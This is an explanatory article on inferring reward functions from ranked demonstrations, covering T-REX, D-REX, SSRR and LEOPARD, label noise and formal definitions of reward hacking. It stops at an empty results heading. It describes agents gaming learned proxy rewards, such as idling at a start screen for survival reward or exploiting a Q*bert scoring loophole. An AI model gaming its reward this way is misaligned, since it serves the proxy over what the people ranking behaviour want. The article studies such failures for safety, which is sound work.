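# Learning Reward Functions from Ranked Demonstrations and Detecting Reward Hacking

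## The problem: judging behaviour without seeing the score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A programmer usually writes the reward function, which might give a point for each goal and a penalty for each collision. For many tasks nobody knows how to write one, but the agent can instead infer it from examples of people or other programs attempting the task. One method uses ranked demonstrations, which are recorded attempts that someone has put in order from worse to better. The agent fits a reward function to this ranking and then trains to maximise it. Because the function is only an estimate, the agent can learn behaviour that gets a high estimated reward but is useless to the person who did the ranking. Researchers call this reward hacking.

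Much of the early work used Atari video games with the score hidden. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from recordings of play ranked by quality. The recordings showed the screen but not the score or the player's joystick moves. The learner had to work out what the players were trying to do, well enough to play better than the best player recorded.

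### States, policies and returns

A state is the situation the agent is in, roughly what the screen shows in an Atari game. In each state the agent takes an action according to its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of states (and sometimes actions) in one run of the game. A demonstration is a trajectory that the learner receives as an example, good or bad.

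A reward function assigns a number to each state. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return. Many formulas also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

The true reward expresses what the person wants, and the learner never sees it. The learned reward is a proxy that the learner fits to the rankings. In the Atari experiments, the true reward is the game's score, so the experimenters can check how well the learner did. Outside the laboratory, there is often no score to check. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane choice and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive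 competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

### The ceiling on classical inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual problem by inferring a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined it as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Because they assume the behaviour is optimal, their method looks for a reward under which the demonstrator could not have done better.

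Too many rewards pass that test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes every policy optimal, as The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the rewards that pass. They preferred rewards that put the demonstrator's action well ahead of the next best one, and they favoured small rewards, so that only a few states carry any. More data of the same kind would not have identified a single reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

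Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this. They assumed that the reward is linear, that is, a weighted sum of features:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state (has the car just hit something, is it in the middle lane) and w is a list of weights. The assumption is milder than it looks, since a feature can be as complicated as one likes, for instance the output of a neural network. Its great convenience is that the weights come out of the sum. If Φ(π) stands for the feature counts of a policy π, meaning the expected total of each feature over a run, then the value of the policy is simply

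$$J(\pi) = w \cdot \Phi(\pi)$$

Two policies with the same feature counts therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng built their algorithm on this. It starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the margin has shrunk to some small ε. A mixture of the collected policies then has feature counts within ε of the expert's, and for any weights of length at most 1,

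$$|\,w \cdot \Phi(\pi) - w \cdot \Phi(\pi_E)\,| \le \varepsilon$$

where π_E is the expert's policy. The learner never needs to find the true weights, and often will not.

Because the inequality bounds the absolute difference, the mixture can't do much worse than the expert or much better. This works well when the demonstrator is a skilled driver, but a learner trained on a clumsy driver will be clumsy too. This is Brown and colleagues' main criticism of IRL in general, since a method that looks for a reward under which the demonstrator seems near-optimal will treat the demonstrator's mistakes as part of the goal. Later variants, such as maximum entropy IRL, allow for occasional mistakes but keep the same aim. One way to exceed this limit was already known. The learner could be told in advance which features are good and which are bad, but this requires hand-made features and someone who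 knows their signs.

### What a ranking adds

Suppose that a shooting game has two features that matter, aliens shot and lives lost, and that the true reward is 1 point per alien and minus 5 per life. Three recorded runs look like this:

| Run | Aliens shot | Lives lost | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −3 |

The learner sees the runs and their ranking (A best, C worst) but not the last column. In run B, the player shoots nine more aliens than in C but loses one more life. B still ranks higher, so a life must be worth less than nine aliens. In run A, the player shoots three fewer aliens than in B but loses one fewer life. A ranks higher, so a life must be worth more than three aliens. Compared with C, run A has six more aliens shot and the same number of lives lost, so its higher rank shows that shooting aliens is good. Run A alone, given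 as an expert's demonstration, would have been consistent with a reward of zero.

Each comparison requires that w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) be greater than zero, which rules out half the space of possible weights. The all-zero reward fails every comparison because it gives all runs the same return, and a strict ranking forbids ties. A constant reward also fails, at least when the runs are of equal length.

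Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) show in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that, in some tasks, a wrong reward can make the expert's policy optimal while giving equal value to two other policies whose values are far apart under the true reward. A ranking that includes those two policies forces the learned reward to separate them. They also prove that a complete ranking of the policies never leaves more uncertainty about the reward weights than knowing only the best policy does. If each comparison cut the space of possible weights at random, removing x per cent of it would take log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) comparisons, or about seven for 99 per cent. They acknowledge that real comparisons are not random cuts. Ten runs that all make the same trade between aliens and lives will barely narrow the range of possible weights for a life, however carefully someone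 ranks them.

The same paper gives a sufficient condition for the learner to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return must exceed the sum of two terms: the largest gap in feature counts between the learner's policy and the optimal one, and 2/(1 − γ) times the learned reward's worst error in any state. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so with an error of 0.01 in even one state, the guarantee requires a shortfall of more than 2. This condition is hard to meet in a large environment, but it explains why poor demonstrations can be a good place to start, since they leave the most room for improvement.

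People do not rank perfectly, and two runs may be nearly as good as each other, so the usual methods treat a ranking as evidence and leave some room for error. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two returns into a probability. If J(A) and J(B) are the returns of two trajectories under some reward function, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{J(A)}}{e^{J(A)} + e^{J(B)}}$$

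For runs A and B, with returns of 3 and 1, this gives a probability of 20.1/(20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Doubling all the weights keeps the runs in the same order but raises the probability to 0.98, so larger weights correspond to assuming that the ranking is more reliable. The all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of one half. The model does not strictly rule this reward out, but any reward that orders the runs correctly makes the ranking more probable. Fitting a reward means adjusting it to make the person's stated preferences as probable as possible.

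### When a proxy can be hacked

A learned reward in which a life is worth eight aliens fits the ranking of the three runs, although the true value is five. If the agent trains on this learned reward, it may eventually find a timid style of play that saves one more life per game but shoots six fewer aliens. This would raise its learned reward by 2 points per game and lower its true reward by 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this pattern into a formal definition. Take two reward functions, the true one and the proxy, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

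$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable. The definition assumes nothing about how the agent searches, because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through.

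Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. If the robot can act at random some of the time, this proxy is hackable too. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first is a hack because it raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

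Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two are equivalent, putting all policies in the same order. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, every reward is linear if each state-action pair has its own feature. The feature counts are then visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state. We can therefore picture a reward as an arrow in the space of visit counts, with value rising along the arrow, ignoring directions in which no policy can move. If two arrows point different ways, some small step goes up along one and down along the other, and with stochastic policies there is always room to take that step. The only exceptions are when the arrows point the same way, which makes the rewards equivalent, or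 when one has length zero, which makes that reward trivial.

Restricting attention to good policies does not help, because the theorem holds for any set of policies with some volume. Such sets include all policies within a small distance of the best and all nearly deterministic policies. Finite sets are different because they have gaps that the step can fall into, and a second result in the same paper states that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that this second result fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. It also confirmed the first result, deriving it as a special case of a wider theory that covers errors in an agent's model of its environment as well.

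To be safe in this sense, a learned reward would have to rank every possible policy in the same order as the true reward does, but it is learned from only a limited number of comparisons between a limited number of runs. In the shooting game, any value for a life between three and nine fits the ranking, but only a value of exactly five prevents hacking if the agent can trade aliens for lives at every rate. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

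However, calling a pair of reward functions hackable is a weak claim. It means that a bad step exists somewhere, not that the step is likely in training or that much true reward would be lost. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to reach in training. The paper that proposed the definition concedes that it is "arguably too strict" and cites an experiment with hand-made proxies in which optimisation led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the hackability of a pair does not determine whether the trained policy does good or harm.

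Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to what people worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits, and hacking occurs when the best policy under that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which adopts this definition, calls it less strict than the earlier one. The definition does reflect where the danger lies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that the proxy and the true reward may diverge without limit wherever the reference policy never goes, and that hard optimisation may reach those regions. A reward fitted to a handful of demonstrations has the same problem. But checking either definition directly requires access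 to the true reward, which the learner doesn't have.

Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Many of the methods for doing this with ranked demonstrations come from Brown's 2020 dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and related papers. A person ranks the demonstrations, the learner fits a reward to the ranking, and someone checks that reward on behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. The learner then samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over rewards that could explain the ranking, and uses the samples to compute a lower bound on the value of each candidate policy. A policy with a high learned return but a poor lower bound is suspect. The last step is to respond to any such policy, for example by asking for more rankings or training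 a more cautious policy.

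## Collecting and ranking the demonstrations

Most experiments in this field use a ranking that would be unavailable outside a laboratory. To test T-REX on eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained a game-playing agent on the true score, saved copies of it as it improved, and recorded 12 games played by copies of different skill. They sorted the recordings by score and gave the learner the order without the scores. This fairly tests whether a learner can recover a reward from a correct ranking. On a task with no score, the ranking must come from another source and will contain mistakes.

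### Where rankings come from

The most obvious way to get rankings is to have a person watch the runs. Twelve runs make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so comparing every pair is tedious but possible. An earlier Atari method used 3,400 preferences, collected throughout training, and started from demonstrations that were on average 38 times better than T-REX's. T-REX needs all its labels before training begins, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour while it plays 50 million frames. But the labels cover only the recorded behaviour, not what the agent discovers later.

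People can also rate runs instead of comparing them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits rewards to ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". This takes one judgement per run instead of one per pair, but a three-point scale cannot show which of two good runs is better. If the archive of runs is large, a person can rank just a few of them. *TROFI* (2025) fits a T-REX reward to a ranked subset and uses it to score every state in the archive.

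A learner's attempts can be ranked by time, without anyone having to judge them, if its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. Brown and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots that had to travel forward as far as possible, using eight sets of demonstrations. With the demonstrations ranked by time, T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight sets, and it failed on the eighth even with the true ranking. On the worst set for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 3.7, while T-REX covered 15.1 with the true ranking and 10.7 with the time ranking. However, the learner in these demonstrations was an algorithm training on the true reward, so it could be expected to improve, whereas a person practising a task may have long plateaus and bad days.

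AI models can also do the ranking. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model that takes both images and text, to compare clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, and up to 40% of its labels were wrong. That model dates from 2024, so current ones would probably make fewer errors. In *Preference VLM* (2025), a model labels the pairs, and an algorithm checks each label against the prediction of the reward function learned so far. People label a sample of the pairs where the match is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

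### How many wrong labels a learner can stand

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking mistakes affect T-REX on Hopper. They took the true ranking of nine poor runs, swapped neighbours at random, and counted the share of pairs that ended up in the wrong order. T-REX performed well until about 15% of pairs were wrong (five or six of the 36), and got gradually worse after that. Swapping neighbours is mild noise, because it mostly misorders runs that are close in rank.

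They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rank the Atari recordings. The workers saw two videos side by side with a short description of the game's goal, and chose the better one or "Not Sure". The researchers collected six labels for each pair and used the most common one. They discarded pairs with a tie or a majority for "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66. Brown and colleagues report that the remaining labels were 63% to 88% accurate, although their detailed results show 58.6% for Enduro, a racing game.

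| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

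With the crowd's labels, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Seven games had more than 15% of their labels wrong, so the Hopper figure is not a general limit. Label accuracy predicted the outcome poorly. T-REX did as well on Beam Rider with 63% correct labels as with a perfect ranking, but failed on Pong with 80%. Which pairs are wrong presumably matters as much as how many. These scores are the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were weak enough to be easy to beat.

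Newer work supports the suspicion about which pairs get mislabeled. People make more mistakes when two runs look alike, or when they differ only in a small detail such as a barely visible ball. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such errors by making the chance of a wrong label depend on the features of the two runs. They tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong labels, with 10% to 40% of labels flipped. In some settings it did much worse than with the same amount of random noise, and in most settings methods with no filter beat it. This is likely because such filters flag labels that don't fit the rest, and mistakes that people make consistently fit quite well. Language models' errors followed a pattern similar to the simulated human ones.

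Huang and colleagues train three reward networks side by side. Each network selects the pairs it fits best and passes them to another as probably correct. When they also used one to three expert demonstrations, their robot arm succeeded up to 90% of the time even though 40% of the labels were wrong. But they had flipped those labels at random, which is the easier case.

Real labels can be worse than any in these simulations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% of the human preference labels in one dataset and 55% in another contradicted the true reward, compared with the 50% expected from random labels. Both datasets were for a pen-turning task from Adroit, a benchmark with a simulated robot hand. Perhaps the labellers were judging something other than what the benchmark rewards, in which case asking more people the same question would not help.

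### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX, the method that Brown and colleagues introduced a few months after T-REX, needs no ranking from anyone. It makes bad runs on purpose and ranks them by how much damage it did. The steps are:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. This is called behavioural cloning, and the clone usually plays about as well as the average demonstration.
2. Choose a series of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each level, let the clone play several runs, replacing its action with a random one with probability ε.
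3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more noise, and treat runs at the same level as equal.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX, and train a new policy on that reward.

On Atari, Brown and colleagues started from ten unranked demonstrations and did 20 runs at each of five noise levels. This gives 4,000 ranked pairs without human labels. Unlike T-REX, D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning.

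The method assumes that the clone is much better than random play and that more noise makes it worse. Brown and colleagues support this with a simple calculation. Suppose that the clone chooses the best action with probability q, and that there are so many actions that a random one is almost never best. The noisy clone then makes a mistake with probability

$$1 - q(1 - \varepsilon)$$

For q = 0.6, this is 0.4 without noise, 0.7 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 1. Over a long run, more noise will almost certainly produce more mistakes. However, the calculation treats all states alike and counts mistakes without measuring how much each one reduces performance. In tests on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, average performance did fall almost steadily as the noise rose.

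D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of these nine tasks. On Beam Rider it scored 7,220, against 2,216 for the best demonstration, and on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, it scored 973 against 188. The gain on Seaquest was small, 801 against 720. On Q*bert it scored 22,544 against 850 by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The true reward is the game score, so this isn't reward hacking under the definition used here, although a demonstrator is unlikely to have intended it. As with T-REX, these figures are the best of three training runs.

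The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5, compared with 14 for the best demonstration and 8.6 for the clone, which used no learned reward. Even a reward of one point for every step survived led to a better score, −5.3. Brown and colleagues don't explain the failure, but in their T-REX experiments the learned reward for Pong favoured long games with no clear winner. Noise may have the same effect, since a very noisy player loses quickly, which makes long games look good.

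The Atari version also needed some demonstrations added by hand. Without them, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues added four runs in which the player does nothing for 500 steps and ranked them below all the others. This was an early case of repairing a reward function by ranking the behaviour that exploits it. Adding noise to a player who is trying to win would rarely have produced such runs.

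### When more noise is a poor guide

A ranking by noise level doesn't show how much worse each run is. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, added noise to well-trained policies on ten tasks. As noise increased, performance typically followed an S-shaped curve, flat, then steep, then flat again, with the steep part in a different place for each task. They also proved that if three runs have different noise levels and nothing else constrains their returns, D-REX will place the middle return exactly halfway between the other two, whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100% or 0, 1 and 100%. In practice the runs share many states, which constrains their returns, but the ranking itself contains no information about the gaps between them.

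Their alternative, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations by adversarial IRL, in which a network learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's own runs. It then adds noise to the policy, uses the rough reward to estimate how performance falls as the noise increases, fits an S-shaped curve to the estimates, and trains a final reward to match the curve. On Hopper, returns under this final reward had a correlation of 0.94 with the true returns, compared with −0.02 for D-REX.

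On Hopper, D-REX's learned reward correlated poorly with the true one because of the runs it was trained on, not because it used a ranking. When Chen and colleagues gave SSRR the same noisy runs of a cloned policy that D-REX had used, it did no better (−0.05). When they gave D-REX the runs from their own adversarial policy, its correlation rose to 0.88. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the ranking did matter. With the same runs from the adversarial policy, D-REX reached only 0.20 and SSRR 0.97. Policies trained with D-REX still beat the best demonstration on all three robots in the comparison, although SSRR's policies beat it by much more. For both methods, Chen and colleagues chose the best of five learned rewards by its correlation with the true one, which a real user could not do.

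Noise has two further weaknesses. It does little harm while a robot stands idle but a lot during a difficult movement, so two runs at the same noise level can differ greatly. Some policies are also worse than random. A cheetah robot that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backward earns less, so a ranking by noise contains no example of running backward. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, instead tried to make bad policies by giving the learner fewer demonstrations, a smaller network or sparser connections. Sparser connections worked very well on HalfCheetah, where the final policy scored 8,022 against 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, all three methods produced policies that scored about 61% as much as the best demonstration. Chen et al. conclude that probably no single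 way of degrading a policy suits every task.

### What each pair rules out

Whatever its source, a correctly ranked pair rules out half of the possible reward weights. In the shooting game with runs A, B and C, a reward has two weights, one for aliens shot and one for lives lost. Each possible reward can be drawn as a direction on a compass, with the weight for aliens pointing east and the weight for lives lost pointing north. The true reward, with weights 1 and −5, points almost due south. The rewards that give runs A and B equal returns lie on a straight line through the centre, and ranking A above B rules out every reward on one side of it. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is called a half-space.

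Brown and colleagues estimate that about seven random comparisons remove 99% of the ambiguity. In their derivation, each comparison halves the number of wrong rewards that remain, so seven leave 1/128 of them, or 0.8%. They assume that the pairs are drawn at random from all possible correct pairs, and that every wrong reward is equally likely to be ruled out by any pair.

Real pairs differ from this in several ways. Many of them are redundant. If A is better than B and B is better than C, it follows that A is better than C, so that pair rules out nothing new. In a ranking of 12 runs without ties, all 66 pairs follow from the 11 pairs of neighbours, so there are at most 11 separate cuts. (The other pairs are still useful when labels are unreliable, because correct labels can outvote a wrong one.)

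Some wrong rewards are also harder to catch than others. A reward that makes lives valuable and aliens worthless will fail on many pairs. If a life is truly worth 5 aliens, a reward that sets it at 5.1 fails only on pairs that trade lives for aliens at a rate between those two numbers. The halving therefore slows down as the learner gets close to the true reward.

The number of features matters too, although it doesn't appear in the formula. The Atari reward networks end in a layer of 64 features. Seven comparisons can constrain at most seven directions in a space of 64 weights, so the weights can change in at least 57 independent directions without affecting any comparison. The rewards that fit the comparisons may fill less than 1% of the original volume and still assign completely different values to behaviour that is missing from the runs.

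Well-chosen pairs, however, can do better than random ones. In the shooting game, the pairs A over B and B over C leave a wedge of 12 degrees out of 360, or 3.4% of all directions, while two random cuts would leave 25% on average. The wedge is narrow because the two pairs limit the value of a life from opposite sides, to between three and nine aliens. Suppose someone adds run D, with five aliens shot and one life lost, which ranks between B and C. Two of the three new pairs, A over D and D over C, only confirm that shooting aliens is good. The third, B over D, means that six aliens are worth more than a life, which lowers the upper limit from nine to six.

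### Rankings with gaps

People often can't give a full ranking. Someone may have two good demonstrations, a recording of a crash and a few dozen scattered comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025; this is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown of T-REX) presents LEOPARD, a method that treats all of this as partial orderings, which rank some runs above others and leave the remaining pairs open. Good demonstrations rank above all of the agent's own attempts, and bad demonstrations rank below them. If the person has also ranked the good or the bad demonstrations among themselves, LEOPARD adds that order.

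For each run τ in an ordering, LEOPARD computes the probability that someone would choose it from a set containing τ and every run ranked below it:

$$\frac{e^{\beta J(\tau)}}{e^{\beta J(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} e^{\beta J(\tau')}}$$

Here J is the return under the learned reward and β represents how reliable that kind of feedback is. With only one run below τ and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If runs A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and −3, the probability that A ranks above both B and C is 0.88 and the probability that B ranks above C is 0.98, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.86. LEOPARD adjusts the reward to maximize the probability of all the orderings together, trains the agent for a while, collects new comparisons of its attempts, and repeats.

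LEOPARD scored 5,650 on HalfCheetah when half of the feedback was demonstrations and half was comparisons. The usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards reached 1,540 at best. LEOPARD also scored higher on the three other tasks. When Brown, Ek and Mullins replaced four of eight good demonstrations with bad ones, the score fell from 5,020 to 2,870 on HalfCheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. A similar replacement helped on Cliff Walking, a small grid world where one wrong step is heavily penalized. Since the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, these results show that a bad demonstration is usually less useful than a good one, but they don't show that it does harm.

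All of the feedback came from programs with access to the true reward, so nobody knows yet how well LEOPARD works with human labels. Ranking good demonstrations above everything the agent does is also risky, because the ranking becomes false as soon as the agent outperforms the demonstrations. This could limit the agent's performance if the demonstrator is unskilled.

### Choosing what to rank

No experiment has established a minimum number of runs. Twelve were enough for most of the Atari games, and the robot experiments used between 9 and 40. A careful person can sort 12 runs with about 30 comparisons instead of comparing all 66 pairs, and can use the time saved to judge difficult pairs twice or ask a second person.

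Pairs with similar returns deserve most of this effort. People often rank them incorrectly, and for the robot tasks Brown and colleagues discarded pairs with noise levels less than 0.3 apart. But a pair of runs that are about equally good for different reasons is very informative, because it shows how much of one quality makes up for a given loss of another. It is safe to discard pairs of runs that look alike and have similar returns.

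The runs should range from the best available to very bad ones, including some that do nothing and some that do the opposite of the task. Noise alone will not produce such bad runs. Given LEOPARD's results, a few of them are probably enough, and they should not replace good runs.

Coverage is harder to judge than quality. If every good run is long and every bad run is short, a reward for length fits the ranking as well as a reward for skill, and the learner may pick the wrong one. Including a long, useless run and a short, excellent one would distinguish the two. The same problem arises with any other feature that correlates with quality in the recordings. When the order comes from noise, time or an AI model, a person should watch a few dozen pairs to estimate how many are misordered and whether the errors share a pattern. Some of the ranked runs should be kept out of the fitting and used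 to check the reward.

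## Fitting a reward function to the rankings

T-REX turns a ranking into a policy in two stages. It first trains a neural network to predict, from the screen alone, which of two recordings ranks higher. It then uses the network's output as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Older IRL methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's, compute a new best policy every time they adjust the reward, which is slow in a large environment. T-REX avoids this by learning the reward without playing the game, before it trains a policy.

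### The loss function

The network takes in a state s and outputs a single number, the predicted reward R̂(s). In the Atari experiments a state is a stack of four consecutive frames, so the network can pick up motion. The learner adds up the predicted rewards over a recording to get its predicted return, and puts the returns of the worse run τᵢ and the better run τⱼ into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training minimises the loss

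$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}, \qquad \hat J(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat R_\theta(s)$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and the sum runs over the ranked pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for a classifier with two possible answers. If the predicted returns are 3 for the better run and 1 for the worse one, the formula gives the correct order a probability of 0.88, and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal returns add 0.69, and returns of 1 and 3, the wrong way round, add 2.13.

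Individual states have no labels, so the network must infer their rewards from the rankings of whole runs. Each training step raises the predicted reward of every state in the better run and lowers it for every state in the worse one. These changes are larger when the network assigns more probability to the wrong order. They roughly cancel for states that appear equally often in better and worse runs. The network therefore learns to assign higher reward to whatever is more common in better runs, whether it causes good play or only accompanies it.

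### Training on short clips

Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, very few for a network that has to interpret images. Brown and colleagues therefore cut clips of 50 to 100 observations from the runs, formed 6,000 pairs of them, and gave each clip the rank of its run. This let them train an expressive network on a handful of demonstrations.

Training on clips makes the labels noisy, because each clip is labelled by the ranking of its whole run. In the shooting game, if run A ranks above run B, the label favours A's clip even though it might show the player losing a life while B's clip shows the player shooting two aliens. Such errors should average out over thousands of clips if the better run is better most of the time, but not if the difference lies in one decisive moment that few clips contain. The clips also add no new judgements, so if someone ranked two runs the wrong way round, all the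 clips from that pair inherit the mistake.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues make a related objection in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). Two segments of a long task may come from different stages, which makes them hard to compare even for a person watching. One might show a robot neatly placing the first plate, and the other a robot clumsily placing the last.

T-REX deals with this by restricting when clips start. The learner picks a random clip from the worse run, then a clip of equal length from the better run that starts at the same time step or later. If the worse clip starts at step 400, the better clip can start at step 400 or 900 but not at step 50. Brown and colleagues found this worked better than choosing both clips freely. They suggest it avoids comparing the late part of a bad run with the early part of a good one, and encourages a reward that rises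 as the player gets further into the game.

The rule can also lead the network to reward the wrong thing. The better clip never starts earlier than the worse one, so on-screen signs that the game has been going on for a while will tend to appear in the better clip. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, those signs are missing bricks, and rewarding them is correct. But in a game where time passes without progress, the network may learn to reward the passing of time.

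Because the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every state changes both totals by the same amount and doesn't change the loss. Training on the clips therefore can't determine whether the reward for an ordinary state should be slightly positive or slightly negative. This doesn't matter if every game lasts equally long. But if a game can end early, a small positive reward per step rewards the agent just for surviving, and a small negative one gives it an incentive to end the game.

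On Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on a reward fitted to short clips scored no points. Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole runs, which they shortened by dropping up to five frames from the start and then keeping only one frame in every three to six. With this change, T-REX scored about seven times as much as the best demonstration. The paper doesn't say why clips failed. Perhaps a few seconds of driving look much the same in a good race and a bad one.

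### Hiding the score

Atari games usually display the score on screen, so a reward network might learn to use the score, for example by counting its digits, instead of learning about the game itself. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of remaining lives in every game. They also masked other indicators in particular games, including the car's position in the race in Enduro and the power level and inventory in Hero.

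Masking makes the experiment a fair test of learning from behaviour, but it can remove information that matters. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Brown and colleagues masked the oxygen meter, so the learned reward could not directly penalise low oxygen. Choosing what to mask also requires knowing the game, and for a household robot, nobody has a list of the shortcuts a network might find in the video.

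To see what the networks had learned, Brown and colleagues covered small patches of the screen one at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the predicted reward depended mostly on the remaining bricks. In Space Invaders, the frame with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had got that far. A reward that rises as aliens are destroyed can keep rising beyond the best demonstration. Oddly, the test also showed that the Space Invaders network was sensitive to the barriers but not to the player's ship.

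### Training a policy on the learned reward

The second stage uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent on each game for 50 million frames with the learned reward in place of the score. To keep the rewards on a manageable scale, Brown and colleagues first passed each one through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

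Applying the sigmoid to the predicted rewards changes what the agent maximises. Every step now earns a positive reward, so a longer game earns more, other things being equal. The sigmoid can also reverse the order of two runs. A run with predicted rewards of 10 and −2 has a return of 8, and a run with rewards of 1 and 1 has a return of 2. After the sigmoid, the returns are 1.12 and 1.46. The network was trained to order runs correctly by their returns before the sigmoid, so the correct order is not guaranteed afterwards.

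At least in the closely related D-REX experiments, the learned rewards contained more than a bonus for survival. Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a reward of one point per step, and these agents did worse than D-REX on every game except Pong.

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs to reduce overfitting. (Later work uses disagreement between such networks as a warning sign.) They also added a standard hand-written penalty for using too much force at the joints. The penalty alone did not produce any forward movement, so that movement depended on the learned reward.

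### Results on games and robots

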